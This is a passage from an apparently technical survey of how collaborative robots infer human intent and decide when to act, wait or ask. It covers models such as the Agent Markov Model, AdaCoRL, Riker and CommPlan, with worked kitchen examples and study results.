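The Agent Markov Model, which Vaibhav Unhelkar developed with Julie Shah, describes a person by a visible state s, such as their position, and a hidden state x, such as the place they mean to go next. In Unhelkar (2020), *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the model has four sets of probabilities:

- the hidden state the person starts with
- π(a | s, x), the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action
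- T_s(s′ | s, a), how the visible state changes after an action
- T_x(x′ | x, s, a), how the hidden state changes.

The hidden state could also represent trust, workload or attention, but the model allows only one such variable, and in Unhelkar's tests with people it represents intent. The hidden state can affect the world only through the person's actions.

After seeing an action, the robot updates its belief about the hidden state:

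b′(x′) ∝ Σ_x b(x) × π(a | s, x) × T_x(x′ | x, s, a)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice is still making coffee and a 10% chance that she has moved on to cereal. She then walks towards the cereal cupboard, a move she would make with 5% probability if she were making coffee and 80% if she wanted cereal. This observation alone raises the probability that she wants cereal to 64%. If she also has a 20% chance of finishing the coffee and moving on to cereal at each time step, the probability that she will want cereal at the next step is 71%.

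The model does not require the person to be rational. If someone always takes the long way round, the policy gives that route a high probability. However, a table of observed behaviour cannot be used to predict what people will do in situations that nobody recorded, whereas a planner can still produce a reasonable guess.

### Few labels, plus what the developer knows

If someone labelled the person's intent at every time step, a program could learn the model mostly by counting. But labelling is slow, and asking people about their intentions interrupts the task. Without labels, the program can alternate between using its current probabilities to estimate the intent behind each action and using those estimates to recalculate the probabilities. The estimates and probabilities can end up consistent with each other even when the estimated intents are wrong.

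A developer often knows facts that would rule out such a story, for example that a cook goes from the pantry to a cooking station before wrapping anything. Constrained Variational Inference lets the program use them. For each row of probabilities it keeps a set of positive numbers λ, which work like counts, so the estimated probability of option i is λ_i divided by the sum of the row. The developer's knowledge then becomes a constraint on these numbers:

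| What the developer knows | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Option i is b times as likely as option j | λ_i = b × λ_j |
| Option i has probability b | λ_i = b × Σλ |
| Option i has probability b at most | λ_i ≤ b × Σλ |
| Option i has probability b at least | λ_i ≥ b × Σλ |

Suppose the program counts 6 moves from the pantry to the first cooking station, 2 to the second and 2 to a wrapping station. It would estimate their probabilities as 60%, 20% and 20%. If the developer adds that the cooking stations are equally likely and that wrapping can't come next, the estimates become 50%, 50% and 0%. When the constraints don't fully determine the probabilities, the program looks for the ones that best fit the recordings while obeying the constraints. For locations without constraints, it calculates the probabilities from the counts alone.

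The developer can also specify how long an activity lasts, which sets a lower limit on the probability of continuing it. An activity that lasts ten time steps on average has a 0.9 probability of continuing at each step. This describes real work only crudely, because in the model, one such activity in ten ends after a single step.

### Recovering intent from recordings

Unhelkar tested the method on a sandwich-making task. A person fetches ingredients from a pantry, makes a sandwich with ketchup or mustard at one of two cooking stations, and wraps it in the matching napkin at one of two wrapping stations. These five places are the possible intents.

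The program had 16 recordings of simulated people, each about 200 time steps long. The fully labelled version used about 3,200 labels. The partly labelled versions used about 800, and one of these versions also had about 20 rules from the developer. For real people, a motion-capture glove provided 12 recordings for training and three for testing. The table shows how often each version got the intent wrong in recordings it hadn't seen.

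| Training information | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings without labels | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| Some labels | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Some labels and the developer's rules | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Labels for every time step | 0.2% | 2.7% |

In simulation, the labels accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the error from 30.8% to 1.0%. The figure for real people is missing, so we can't tell how much the rules helped with them. There were also only three test recordings, and the fixed recipe made the order of intents unusually predictable.

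Two other simulations were harder because the program didn't know how many intents there were. In the first, an agent walked back and forth along a line of five squares. Partial information about when and where it changed direction reduced the error from 53% to 14%. In the second, a police car sometimes chased racing drivers, and similar information reduced the error only from 63% to 42%. When the program finds a recurring intent by itself, the developer still has to work out what it means.

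In both simulations, the Agent Markov Model recovered the agent's policy better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. But the inverse reinforcement learning method couldn't represent hidden goals, so its worse results don't show that assuming rationality was the problem. The simulated sandwich-maker was also fairly rational, because Unhelkar created it by applying the softmax rule to a planner.

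### AdaCoRL: planning with the learned model

AdaCoRL (Adaptive Collaboration with Reduced Labeling) uses the learned human model to choose the robot's actions. Unhelkar, Li and Shah introduced it in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019). The developer describes the task, including a reward that the human and robot share, but doesn't have to specify what the person will do. AdaCoRL combines this description with the human model to produce a POMDP. To predict the result of a robot action, it weights each action the person might take at the same time by its probability under the person's policy.

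In the main test, the person walked between three cabinets and two cooking areas while making sandwiches. Three times, the robot had to deliver a missing ingredient to the right cooking area at the right moment. The task has about 2 million states, which combine 16 positions for the person, some 4,000 robot configurations and 30 stages of progress. AdaCoRL's online solver has 0.3 seconds to plan the next action while the robot carries out the current one.

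Nine people worked with the robot, which used three models of human behavior. The researchers wrote one model by hand and learned the other two from 12 recordings of three other people. The recordings did not include every order in which a person could do the task.

| Human model | Average handovers, out of 3 | "The robot and I worked well as a team" (median, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 2.2 | 3 |
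| Learned with every time step labelled | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learned with a quarter of recordings labelled, plus rules | 2.9 | 6 |

The partly labelled model did significantly better than the other two on both measures. Participants thought the robot with the fully labelled model kept the safest distance, probably because it often waited for them in the wrong place.

The model with a quarter of the labels did better than the fully labelled model, which had no rules. When Unhelkar and colleagues removed the rules from the partly labelled model in simulation, its average fell from 1.7 handovers to 1.4, the same as with full labelling. The rules probably helped because they also applied to sequences missing from the recordings. A developer who knew the task less well would have fewer rules to add.

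### Sorting people into types

The Agent Markov Model follows one person's changing intent, but people also differ in how they like to work. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observe that teams tend to use only a few general strategies, even when a task can be done in many ways. A robot can learn these strategies in advance and then work out which one suits a new partner.

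Their program sorts unlabeled demonstrations into types. Each demonstration is a sequence of human and robot actions, and each type is a table showing how likely each action is to follow another. The program starts with random tables, assigns each demonstration to the table that makes it most likely, recalculates the tables, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, for each type, it looks for a reward that would lead a robot to behave as it does in those demonstrations. The type becomes the hidden variable in a MOMDP. It represents what the person wants the robot to do, whereas most earlier models represented what the person intended to do.

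Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in 2015, in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. An industrial robot held a box while a person pretended to refinish its surface with a brush. Fifteen people demonstrated the task by choosing both the robot's actions and their own. The program found four types, which differed in whether the robot moved the box left or right and whether it tilted and lowered the box.

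Another 36 people then did the task in three ways, and the analysis included 30 of them. They directed the robot by voice, worked with a robot that used types and rewards written by an expert, or worked with one that had learned its types and rewards. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot that had learned anticipated their actions than that the voice-controlled robot did. They also found it more responsive than the robot that used the expert's types and rewards.

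The learned version took 102.8 seconds on average, compared with 107.4 for voice control and 111.4 for the expert's version, but these differences were not statistically significant. In a later analysis, the learned version was faster than voice control in two of the four places where people stood and slower in a third, where a few simple commands were enough. Anticipation seems to have helped most when people had trouble working out how the robot should move the box.

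The experiment provides less evidence that people have lasting types. The researchers told participants where to stand and which side of the box to work on, and each person did the task from all four places. The robot was therefore largely inferring the person's current situation, which would change as soon as they moved.

### People who adapt to the robot

A robot that follows the person's preference may miss a better way of doing the task. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should sometimes lead, because it may have information its partner lacks. In one of their examples, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. Facing the door lets the robot see where they are going, but the person may start turning the table the other way.

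In their bounded-memory model, the person remembers only the last few steps and uses them to guess the robot's plan. The person then switches to that plan with probability α, called adaptability, which ranges from 0 (never switches) to 1 (always switches). The robot can't observe α, so it treats α as the hidden variable in a MOMDP and learns about it by trying to lead.

Suppose half of all people have an α of 0.75 and the rest have an α of 0. The first time the two partners disagree, the person has a 37.5% chance of switching. If the person doesn't switch, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 50% to 20%, and the chance that they will switch next time falls to 15%. After a second refusal, that chance is about 4%. The table doesn't move while the partners pull in different directions, so the robot should soon give way.

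Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this approach with people carrying a table with a robot, passing a robot in a hallway and steering a robot arm with a joystick. They report that teams performed significantly better with this approach than with a robot that only followed the person, and that people trusted the two robots about equally. In the joystick task, a robot that always ignored the person performed best, but people trusted it less. Its high score was guaranteed because the researchers had decided in advance which goal was better. If they had chosen the wrong goal, a more persuasive robot would have made the team perform worse.

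People can also adapt without copying the robot. In a table-clearing task, the researchers modelled a person who learns what the robot can do from its successes and failures. The robot sometimes failed on purpose at first, so that its partner would learn its limits and plan around them.

### Pretrained models as predictors

Models trained on large amounts of text and images may be able to predict what people want without recordings of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did well in Zhang and colleagues' household test without training for it, but the test measured how useful the model's help was, not how often it correctly predicted what the person wanted.

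*Assistron* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Seventeen novices used speech and a joystick to make a robot rearrange objects to match a layout the robot couldn't see. The robot combined their commands with the model to infer what they wanted. People spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as with the joystick alone. However, they were telling the robot what to do throughout, and commands are easier to interpret than the behaviour of a partner who is busy with their own part of the job.

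Other systems use pretrained models at different stages. In *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose setting the prior with a vision-language model that scores how relevant each visible object is to the user's instruction, but they leave evaluation for later work. In *ProVox* (2025), a language model infers what to do next from everything the human and robot have done so far, without a separate model of the user.

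A pretrained model may predict what people usually do with a mug but not what Alice does with hers. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) points out that the same cue can call for different help depending on the person and what happened earlier. It therefore gives the robot a memory, spanning several days, of how each user has acted and how the robot has helped them. According to *Tru-POMDP* (2025), systems that combine language models with planning algorithms generally assume that the person's goal is known, so they do not account for uncertainty about it.

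### The same person with a different robot

People behave differently around different robots, so a model learned in one setting may be wrong in another. Suppose the robot learned Alice's habits while she made breakfast alone, and now fetches the coffee grounds before she has chosen a container. On half the mornings when she would have had juice, she sees the grounds and decides to have coffee instead. She takes a mug on 73% of mornings, although the robot's model predicts 58%. When she does, the robot calculates a 92% probability that she wanted coffee before seeing the grounds, but the correct figure is 73%. If it then learns from these mornings without allowing for its own influence, it will overestimate how much she likes coffee and fetch the grounds even more readily.

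AdaCoRL is open to this kind of error. In its tests, the modelled person's actions depended only on their own position and intent, not on what the robot was doing. Including the robot would have required far more data. With 16 positions and five intents, the policy covers 80 situations, so 3,200 recorded time steps provide an average of 40 for each. Adding the robot's 4,000 configurations would produce 320,000 situations, or about one recorded step for every hundred. A developer can instead include only a few features of the robot's behaviour, as Unhelkar did in a later system, CommPlan, which includes the robot's messages.

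Unhelkar and colleagues tested AdaCoRL on sequences of actions missing from its training data, but they didn't test how accurate a single model of the human remained as the robot's policy changed. With all three models, the robot earned less reward with people than in simulation, although it completed at least as many handovers. For the partly labelled model, the average reward fell from −168 to −278. This may be because people waited for the robot, while the simulated person followed a timetable, but the published measures are not enough to tell.

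The box experiment came closer to testing such a change. People controlled the robot during the demonstrations, but it later chose its own actions with new partners, who still found it responsive. The model probably worked because it represented where people wanted the box, which doesn't depend much on who moves it. A model of how people react to the robot would be less likely to work once the robot chose its own actions.

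People's adaptability carried over only partly, even between two tasks with a robot. Nikolaidis's 2017 thesis, also called *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared how people behaved when carrying a table with a robot and then passing one in a hallway. Of those who had adapted to the robot in the first task, 50% did so in the second, compared with 21% of those who had insisted on their own way. The first task therefore gave the robot some information about a person, but it would still need to test them again.

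Another option is to keep collecting data as the robot's policy changes. In cross-training, which Nikolaidis and colleagues tested in a virtual environment, the person and robot first do their usual jobs and then swap roles. The robot learns from the first round how the person acts and from the second what the person wants it to do. It then works out a new policy, and they repeat both rounds so that the robot can learn how the person responds to that policy. Cross-training made the teams work together more smoothly and increased people's trust in the robot, but it can become tedious for complex tasks because they need many rounds.

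## When to act, wait or ask

Even with a good model of the person, a robot often has to choose between acting on an uncertain guess, watching for longer and interrupting with a question. In Alice's kitchen, the POMDP weighed every outcome in points, so the robot fetched the more likely drink once its probability passed 0.85. Some designers use simpler rules, either because the full problem takes too long to solve or because they would rather limit mistakes than assign points to them.

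### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do by learning something before it acts:

value of information = expected result of learning it and then acting − expected result of acting now

Before Alice touches anything, the robot's best guess is that she wants coffee, and fetching the grounds would earn it 2 points on average. If it knew which drink she wanted, it would always earn 10. Her answer would therefore add 8 points, more than the 3 deducted for asking, so the robot should ask. Once she has taken a mug, fetching the grounds would earn 8.3 points on average. An answer would then add only 1.7, so the robot should not ask.

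The concept of value of information comes from decision theory, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in 1961. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to AI agents that must either ask a user to clarify a request or act on one reading of it. The choice depends on how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do and how much effort the user would need to answer.

Another rule limits risk directly. The designer sets the highest acceptable chance of a wrong guess, and the robot asks or waits whenever its best guess is more likely than that to be wrong. The table compares the two rules for Alice's drink.

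| | Best guess | Chance it is wrong | Value of an answer | If a question costs 3 points | If the risk limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alice acts | Coffee | 40% | 8.0 | Ask | Ask or wait |
| After she takes a mug | Coffee | 8% | 1.7 | Fetch the grounds | Fetch the grounds |
| After she takes a glass | Juice | 17% | 3.4 | Ask | Ask or wait |

The rules agree here only because of the numbers chosen. A wrong drink scores 20 points less than the right one, so an answer is worth 20 points times the chance of a mistake, and a 10% risk limit gives the same decisions as a 2-point penalty for asking. If the penalty were only 1 point, or if a wrong drink lost 40 points instead of 10, asking would be worthwhile even after the mug, but the 10% limit would still let the robot fetch the grounds without asking. A designer who uses a risk limit has to lower it when mistakes become more serious.

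In return, nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for an interruption. It is probably easier for a factory manager to say whether one bad weld in a thousand is acceptable than to say how many bad welds one more question to a worker must prevent to be worth asking.

Seeing which container Alice takes is worth 5.6 points to the robot even if it never asks her anything, and the only penalty is for the delay. The simplest version of the value-of-information rule leaves out the option of watching. It compares asking only with acting at once, so under that rule the robot asks before Alice moves. The POMDP included the value of watching, so its policy was to wait when the delay penalty was small.

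A robot can keep working while it waits for clearer evidence of the person's intent. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a person and a robot work through a set of tasks in the same space, and the robot infers the person's next task from how close they are to it and which way they are heading. The robot switches targets only when its confidence in the person's intent reaches a threshold, and never when it has almost reached its current target. Below the threshold, it continues its current task, or starts the nearest remaining one if it has none. This prevents the robot from turning back and forth whenever its belief changes slightly.

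### Riker: a limit on team failure

Riker applies a risk limit to a whole task. *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation* (Levine, 2019) describes how Riker extends Pike with a belief about the person's intent. Pike's constraints could only allow or forbid juice in a mug, but in Riker the person writing the plan can allow it and also record that it is unlikely.

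The plan keeps its alternative branches, flexible timing and causal links. The belief comes from a Bayesian network, which specifies how probable each of the person's choices is and how one choice affects the others. In outline, the risk of a robot action is the probability that the person will do something that leaves the team unable to finish:

risk of an action = 1 − total probability of the person's choices with which the team can still succeed

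After Alice takes the mug, fetching the grounds has a risk of 8%, the probability that she wants juice. After she takes the glass, fetching the juice has a risk of 17%. Waiting has no risk as long as the robot will find out what she wants in time to fetch it. As the deadline approaches, waiting becomes risky because the plan's timing constraints start to rule out the remaining ways to finish. The deadline also affects what counts as failure. If the robot has time to put the grounds back and get the juice, a wrong guess only slows the team down.

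Riker's limit, Δ, is the highest acceptable probability that the team will fail its task. This is stricter than applying the same limit to each guess. A robot that makes three independent guesses, each with an 8% chance of being wrong, has a 22% chance of making at least one mistake.

The risk also changes as the person acts. Before Alice moves, a policy of fetching whatever her container suggests has a 12% chance of failure, but if she then takes the glass, the chance rises to 17%. Riker therefore reassesses the risk throughout the task. Levine describes Riker's choices as "safe enough" on his web page *Ph.D Research*. Pike used a much weaker test, allowing any action that left at least one successful plan, however improbable.

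When no useful action is safe enough, Riker can ask a question that reduces the uncertainty. After the glass, asking Alice about her drink would cut the risk of fetching the wrong one from 17% to zero, if she answers correctly. Asking whether she wants cereal would barely change that risk, because she nearly always does.

Riker can also warn a person when the risk of failure is high. Suppose Alice is about to leave, the robot has time for only one trip, and she seems equally likely to want either drink. Pike would report no problem, because both drinks are still possible. Riker would calculate a 50% risk of failure whichever drink the robot fetched, and could warn Alice while she still had time to get her own.

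Levine's last extension saves computing time by ignoring very unlikely scenarios. Alice eats a bagel about one morning in a hundred, so a robot could leave out every plan with a bagel and count those mornings as failures. Its estimate of the risk at the start of the day would then be too high by at most one percentage point.

These calculations depend on the probabilities in the network. If the robot assumes a beta of 1 but Alice chooses containers as if beta were 0.2, it calculates an 8% risk after the mug when the true figure is 31%. It would then fetch the grounds, exceeding the 10% limit without detecting it. To test whether a limit holds in practice, a designer would have to check how often guesses that Riker rates as 92% likely are right.

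### What caution costs

A robot with a very low risk limit will often do nothing, and the person then does most of the work. Together with Levine and Zilberstein, Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured this effect. They define relative helpfulness as the share of the person's effort that the robot saves:

relative helpfulness = (cost for the person alone − cost for the team) ÷ cost for the person alone

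If someone needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, the robot's relative helpfulness is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. The figure is negative if the robot makes the job longer, for example by dropping things.

In a simulated test, Riker helped a person make breakfast, which was equally likely to be oatmeal, cereal or waffles. For every breakfast, the robot could start helping at once or wait briefly to see what the person did. The test included 50 simulations at each setting of the risk limit, 2,100 in all. With looser limits, Riker helped more on average but also failed more often, because it sometimes started on the wrong breakfast. As the limit tightened, the amount of help dropped at about 50%. Levine found the same trade-off when Riker played a word-spelling game with blocks.

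The test overstates the benefits of boldness. Each simulation stopped as soon as the team failed, so the robot's helpfulness score left out the work of putting things right. The drop also came at a level of risk few people would accept from a kitchen robot. The researchers used simulated people because the pandemic ruled out tests with real ones, so the results can't show how much failure a person would tolerate in exchange for quicker help.

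Waiting to identify a person's goal does not always delay the task. In another simulation in the same paper, a robot using Ramírez and Geffner's recognition method watched for two steps while the person started on a pie. It then recognised the goal and helped, and the pair finished in six steps, as fast as if they had planned together from the start. The person would have needed ten steps alone. Waiting caused no delay because the person could make good use of the first two steps without help.

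### Broida: which question to ask

A robot that decides to ask still has to choose a question. Broida (2021), in *Active policy querying for dynamic human-robot collaboration tasks*, argues that a robot that only watches its partner learns too little and has to collaborate passively, whereas by asking it can learn what the person will do before they do it. His algorithms search for the questions that most increase the team's probability of success.

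This is the value of information when success is worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose the robot has to fetch one item for Alice's drink and one for her food before she has done anything. In the last 100 mornings, she had coffee with cereal 60 times, juice with cereal 39 times and juice with a bagel once.

| Question | Chance of fetching both items correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "Will you have cereal or a bagel?" | 61% |
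| "Will you have coffee or juice?" | 99% |
| Both questions | 100% |

The robot gains almost nothing by asking Alice about food, even though it isn't certain what she wants to eat. Her answer about the drink nearly determines the whole breakfast. Once she says she wants coffee, the robot has no reason to ask about food, because coffee leaves no time for a bagel.

In a longer task, the number of possible sets of questions grows quickly. With ten things to ask about and three questions allowed, there are 120 sets, even before the robot considers when to ask each question. To evaluate a set, the robot has to work out how it would act after every combination of answers. Broida uses decision graphs, which store the many possible policies compactly by merging the parts they share, so the algorithms can find the best questions quickly.

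He developed four algorithms. One chooses questions to ask before the task begins, one schedules a single question during the task, and one schedules several. The fourth handles tasks in which the partners can't always communicate. Timing matters because Alice's actions may reveal the answer before the robot asks, but an answer that comes after the robot has left for the fridge may be too late to help.

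According to Broida, the algorithms raised the team's success rate by up to 400% in typical scenarios, to five times its original value. A gain that large is possible only if the team succeeded at most 20% of the time when the robot couldn't ask questions. In Alice's case, the robot would be right 60% of the time without asking, so even perfect questions could raise the success rate by only two thirds.

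Broida's objective is only the chance of success, so it gives the robot no reason to stop asking questions. A robot that maximizes only this chance should ask both questions in the table, even though the second adds just one percentage point. Limiting the questions requires an additional rule, such as a fixed number of questions or a penalty for each.

### CommPlan: speaking as one of the robot's actions

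CommPlan, described in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020), includes that cost. It treats speaking as another action in a POMDP, so the robot weighs speaking against moving in the same calculation. The researchers tested it in a kitchen where a person makes sandwiches and a robot arm fills four cups with juice. The cups stand at the two cooking stations and two wrapping stations that the person also needs, and only one partner can work at a station at a time.

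The robot can tell the person its own intent ("I am going to location 3"), ask about theirs ("Where are you going?") or give a command ("Please make the next sandwich at location 2"). A question improves the robot's belief about where the person will go. The other two messages are meant to change where the person goes, which can prevent a clash even if the robot doesn't know what they intended. CommPlan doesn't plan the robot's answers to the person's questions, because its designers assume that a cooperative robot should always answer.

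Ideally, the robot would learn from recordings how people respond to each message. But to make those recordings, the robot would already need some way of deciding when to speak, and a bad method could damage people's trust in the robot. Unhelkar and colleagues therefore learned only how people behave when nobody speaks, and specified the rest by hand.

| Part of the model | Source |
|---|---|
| The task: positions, actions, recipe and reward | Developer |
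| The messages that each partner can use | Developer |
| Where the person goes next and how they move, without any messages | Learned from 12 labelled recordings of three people |
| The chance that the person acts on a command or announcement | Developer |
| The chance that the person answers a question, and that the answer is right | Developer |
| The cost of speaking | Developer |

The learned part is an Agent Markov Model in which the person's hidden state is the place they mean to go next. The developer then specifies how each message changes the model's predictions. For example, a command to use a certain cooking station affects the person only while they are collecting ingredients at the pantry, and they follow it with a set probability called compliance. After the robot announces where it is going, the person avoids that place with another set probability.

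The cost of a message depends on t, the time since the robot last spoke:

cost(t) = ρ_a × e^((1 − t ÷ h) × ln ρ_b)

Here h is the length of the interruption interval, ρ_a is the lowest penalty, and ρ_b is how many times higher the penalty is immediately after a message. In the kitchen, h is 3 seconds, ρ_a is 1 and ρ_b is 15. The penalty for speaking again is 15 points immediately after a message, about 6 after one second, about 2.5 after two seconds, and 1 from three seconds on.

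The formula therefore discourages bursts of speech more than single messages. The penalty is the same whether the person is idle or doing something difficult. A developer can set different penalties for different messages, such as a higher penalty for a command than for a suggestion. For announcements in the kitchen, the robot also loses points if it doesn't do what it said it would, and gains some if it does.

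### The shared-kitchen study

The kitchen task has 39,816 states. Adding the person's hidden destination and the robot's recent messages brings the POMDP to about 31 million states. The robot has 13 actions and 0.3 seconds to choose the next one, so it uses an online solver.

Fifteen people, recruited on the MIT campus, prepared four meals with the robot in each trial, using toy ingredients and sweets in place of juice. After a practice trial, each person did the task twice under each of three conditions, in random order. In the silent condition, the robot never spoke. In the hand-crafted condition, it followed fixed rules:

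- ask when no destination had a probability of at least 35%
- announce its next activity after choosing it
- give a command if it expected the partners to get in each other's way and the person was at the pantry
- say nothing during the three seconds after a message.

In the third condition, CommPlan chose both the movements and the messages.

| | Average task reward | Average time | Robot messages per trial |
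|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-crafted rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than the silent robot (p < 0.05) and the one with hand-crafted rules (p < 0.01). It was also the fastest on average, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The reward penalized collisions as well as time, so part of CommPlan's lead may have come from avoiding collisions.

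Participants' ratings of the collaboration did not differ significantly between the conditions. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed a difference of a few seconds. In an open-ended survey, some participants said they would have liked more "communication back and forth".

With CommPlan, the robot spoke only about once more per trial than with the hand-crafted rules, so the content and timing of its messages seem to have mattered more than their number. In one recorded trial, the robot began by telling the person to make the next sandwich at location 2 because it predicted a clash, and it did not repeat the command once the person had gone there. Later, when it already had a confident prediction of where the person was heading, it said nothing. However, it once announced the same destination twice.

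In the condition with hand-crafted rules, the program that planned the robot's movements did not account for the robot's messages. If the robot had just told the person to use location 2, the planner still predicted that they would choose a station as people do when nobody speaks. CommPlan therefore had two advantages, better-chosen messages and a planner that accounted for their effect, and the study can't separate them. The averages also combine questions, commands and announcements, so they are better evidence for planning when to speak than for asking about intent.

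### Commands and claims

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) directly compared two kinds of message, again using the table-carrying task, in which the robot has to face the door to see it. Their model keeps adaptability from the earlier one and adds compliance, the chance that a person switches to the robot's plan after a spoken command. The robot is uncertain about both and updates its belief as the person responds.

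The robot could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or make a claim about itself, such as "I think I know the best way of doing the task." In the model, the claim can make the person more adaptable, but it doesn't specify which way to rotate the table.

The researchers recruited 151 people online, who watched videos of the task and clicked buttons to turn the table. The instructions made the worse direction look closer, so that people would tend to choose it. Each participant worked with one version of the robot.

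| What the robot could do | Participants who adopted the robot's plan |
|---|---|
| Turn the table without speaking | 60% |
| Turn the table or make the claim | 79% |
| Turn the table or give commands | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either the claim or no speech, which did not differ significantly from each other. The 100% includes some participants who never heard a command, because they gave way after the first disagreement, before the robot had said anything.

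People rated the robot that gave commands about as trustworthy as the one that didn't speak. The researchers could not establish that trust stayed the same for the robot that said it thought it knew the best way, but they did not show that it fell either. Participants' comments were sceptical, and one wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot dropped "I think" and said that it knew the best way. Of these participants, 90% adopted its plan, which was not significantly more than the 79% in the first study, and people still doubted the robot.

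Nikolaidis and colleagues say they compared telling people how to act with telling them why, but the robot never gave a reason. It said only that it knew best, which participants couldn't check. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier study in which a car's explanation that there was an obstacle ahead improved people's driving. Those drivers could see the obstacle. The table-carrying robot could have given an equally good reason, that it couldn't see the door when facing the other way, and the researchers suggest testing such a message. Their experiment didn't test an explanation of this kind, so it is evidence only against unsupported claims.

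Obeying was also easy for people who had no stake in the outcome and only had to click a different button. Commands suit some kinds of uncertainty better than others. When two partners need to avoid using the same cooking station, it hardly matters which of them gives way, and a command settles it quickly. A robot could remove all doubt about Alice's drink by telling her to have coffee, but on mornings when she wants juice, she would get the wrong drink.

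### Putting a price on interruption

Unhelkar and colleagues chose their costs of 1 and 15 by comparing them with the task reward. They call modelling such costs crucial but under-explored, and found them harder to set as the number of possible messages grew. Their study could not show whether the values were right, because participants gave similar ratings to a robot that said nothing and one that spoke five times in a minute and a half.

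The actual burden of a question is hard to measure because it varies with the moment and the person. Answering may take Alice one second if she is waiting for the kettle, but if she is counting scoops of coffee, she may lose her place and have to start again. A person who is asked too many questions can also eventually stop listening. Freedman and Williams mention an earlier study by Baraglia and colleagues in which people wanted some control over when the robot helped but also wanted it to offer help without being asked, so the same person may be annoyed by both a silent robot and a talkative one.

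Researchers have tried several alternatives to a fixed penalty for asking questions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty falls linearly after each question, rather than along a curve as in CommPlan. *PACT* (2026) describes comparison methods that limit how many questions the robot can ask each day. In these methods, a language model receives the time of day, a profile of the person with their personality traits, relevant past intents, the candidate intents, the number of questions already asked and the daily limit. It then decides whether the evidence is consistent enough to act on.

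Users can set a daily limit on questions more easily than a penalty for each one, since most people can say whether they would put up with three questions a day. But the robot then has to decide when to ask. If it has one question left, it should save it for a morning when Alice takes a glass, when the answer is worth 3.4 points, rather than ask after she takes a mug, when the answer is worth 1.7. The limit thus sets a penalty indirectly, because asking now means giving up whatever the robot could have gained by asking later.

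### Wrong answers and silence

The calculations for Alice have so far assumed that she always answers and that the robot always hears her correctly. CommPlan assumes that a person answers a question with probability 0.9 and that the answer the robot hears is true with probability 0.9. It attributes wrong answers mainly to the software that interprets speech, since people seldom mislead a partner on purpose. It also assumes a 1% chance that the person will volunteer the information.

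With these figures, Alice's answer is less useful. Suppose she has taken the glass and the robot gives juice a probability of 83%. If it asks and hears "juice", the probability rises to 98%. If it hears "coffee", her answer conflicts with her taking the glass, and coffee becomes only 65% likely. If she doesn't answer, the probabilities stay the same. On average, asking now improves the robot's result by 1.2 points instead of 3.4. That is less than the 3 points it loses by asking, so it should fetch the juice without asking.

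The 10% risk limit leads to a different decision. Fetching the juice at once is still too risky, so the robot has to ask or wait. If it asks, it has a 31% chance of hearing "coffee" or nothing, and both leave the risk above 10%. It then has to ask again, keep watching or give up. A robot with a strict limit and poor hearing could therefore question Alice repeatedly.

In CommPlan, silence gives no information about where the person is going, because the model assumes that people are equally likely to answer wherever they are headed. Silence may still mean that the person is too busy to talk, in which case the next question will probably go unanswered too. Unhelkar and colleagues set the response probabilities by judgement and used the same ones for every participant. They suggest estimating these probabilities for each person before the task starts.

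*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that makes a similar estimate during the task, of how likely the person is to help on the next turn, and uses it to decide who should do each remaining step. MICoBot asks people to do parts of a job rather than asking what they intend, but it also risks pestering someone who won't cooperate. In one trial, a person refused two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. This is a single case, but the robot gave a reason that bore directly on its request, which the table-carrying robot never did.

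## Goals that change or were never listed

Suppose Alice takes a mug and fills the kettle, then decides she would rather have juice. Or suppose she wanted tea all along, but tea isn't on the robot's list of possible goals. Most of the methods described so far handle both cases badly because they assume that the person keeps one goal throughout and that this goal is on the list. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* states both assumptions explicitly. The Agent Markov Model drops the first by including the probability of moving from one intent to the next, but it still requires a list of possible intents.

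### A belief too strong to change

In a longer version of the drink example, coffee and juice start out equally likely, and each step Alice takes is four times as likely for the drink she is making as for the other. She takes six steps towards coffee, then changes her mind and starts on juice. If the robot treats her goal as fixed, each coffee step multiplies the odds of coffee by four and each juice step divides them by four, so the robot needs to see six juice steps just to bring its belief in coffee back to 50%.

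The robot can instead allow a small probability ε that Alice switches between one step and the next. Before weighing each new action, it adjusts its belief:

b(coffee) → (1 − ε) × b(coffee) + ε × b(juice)

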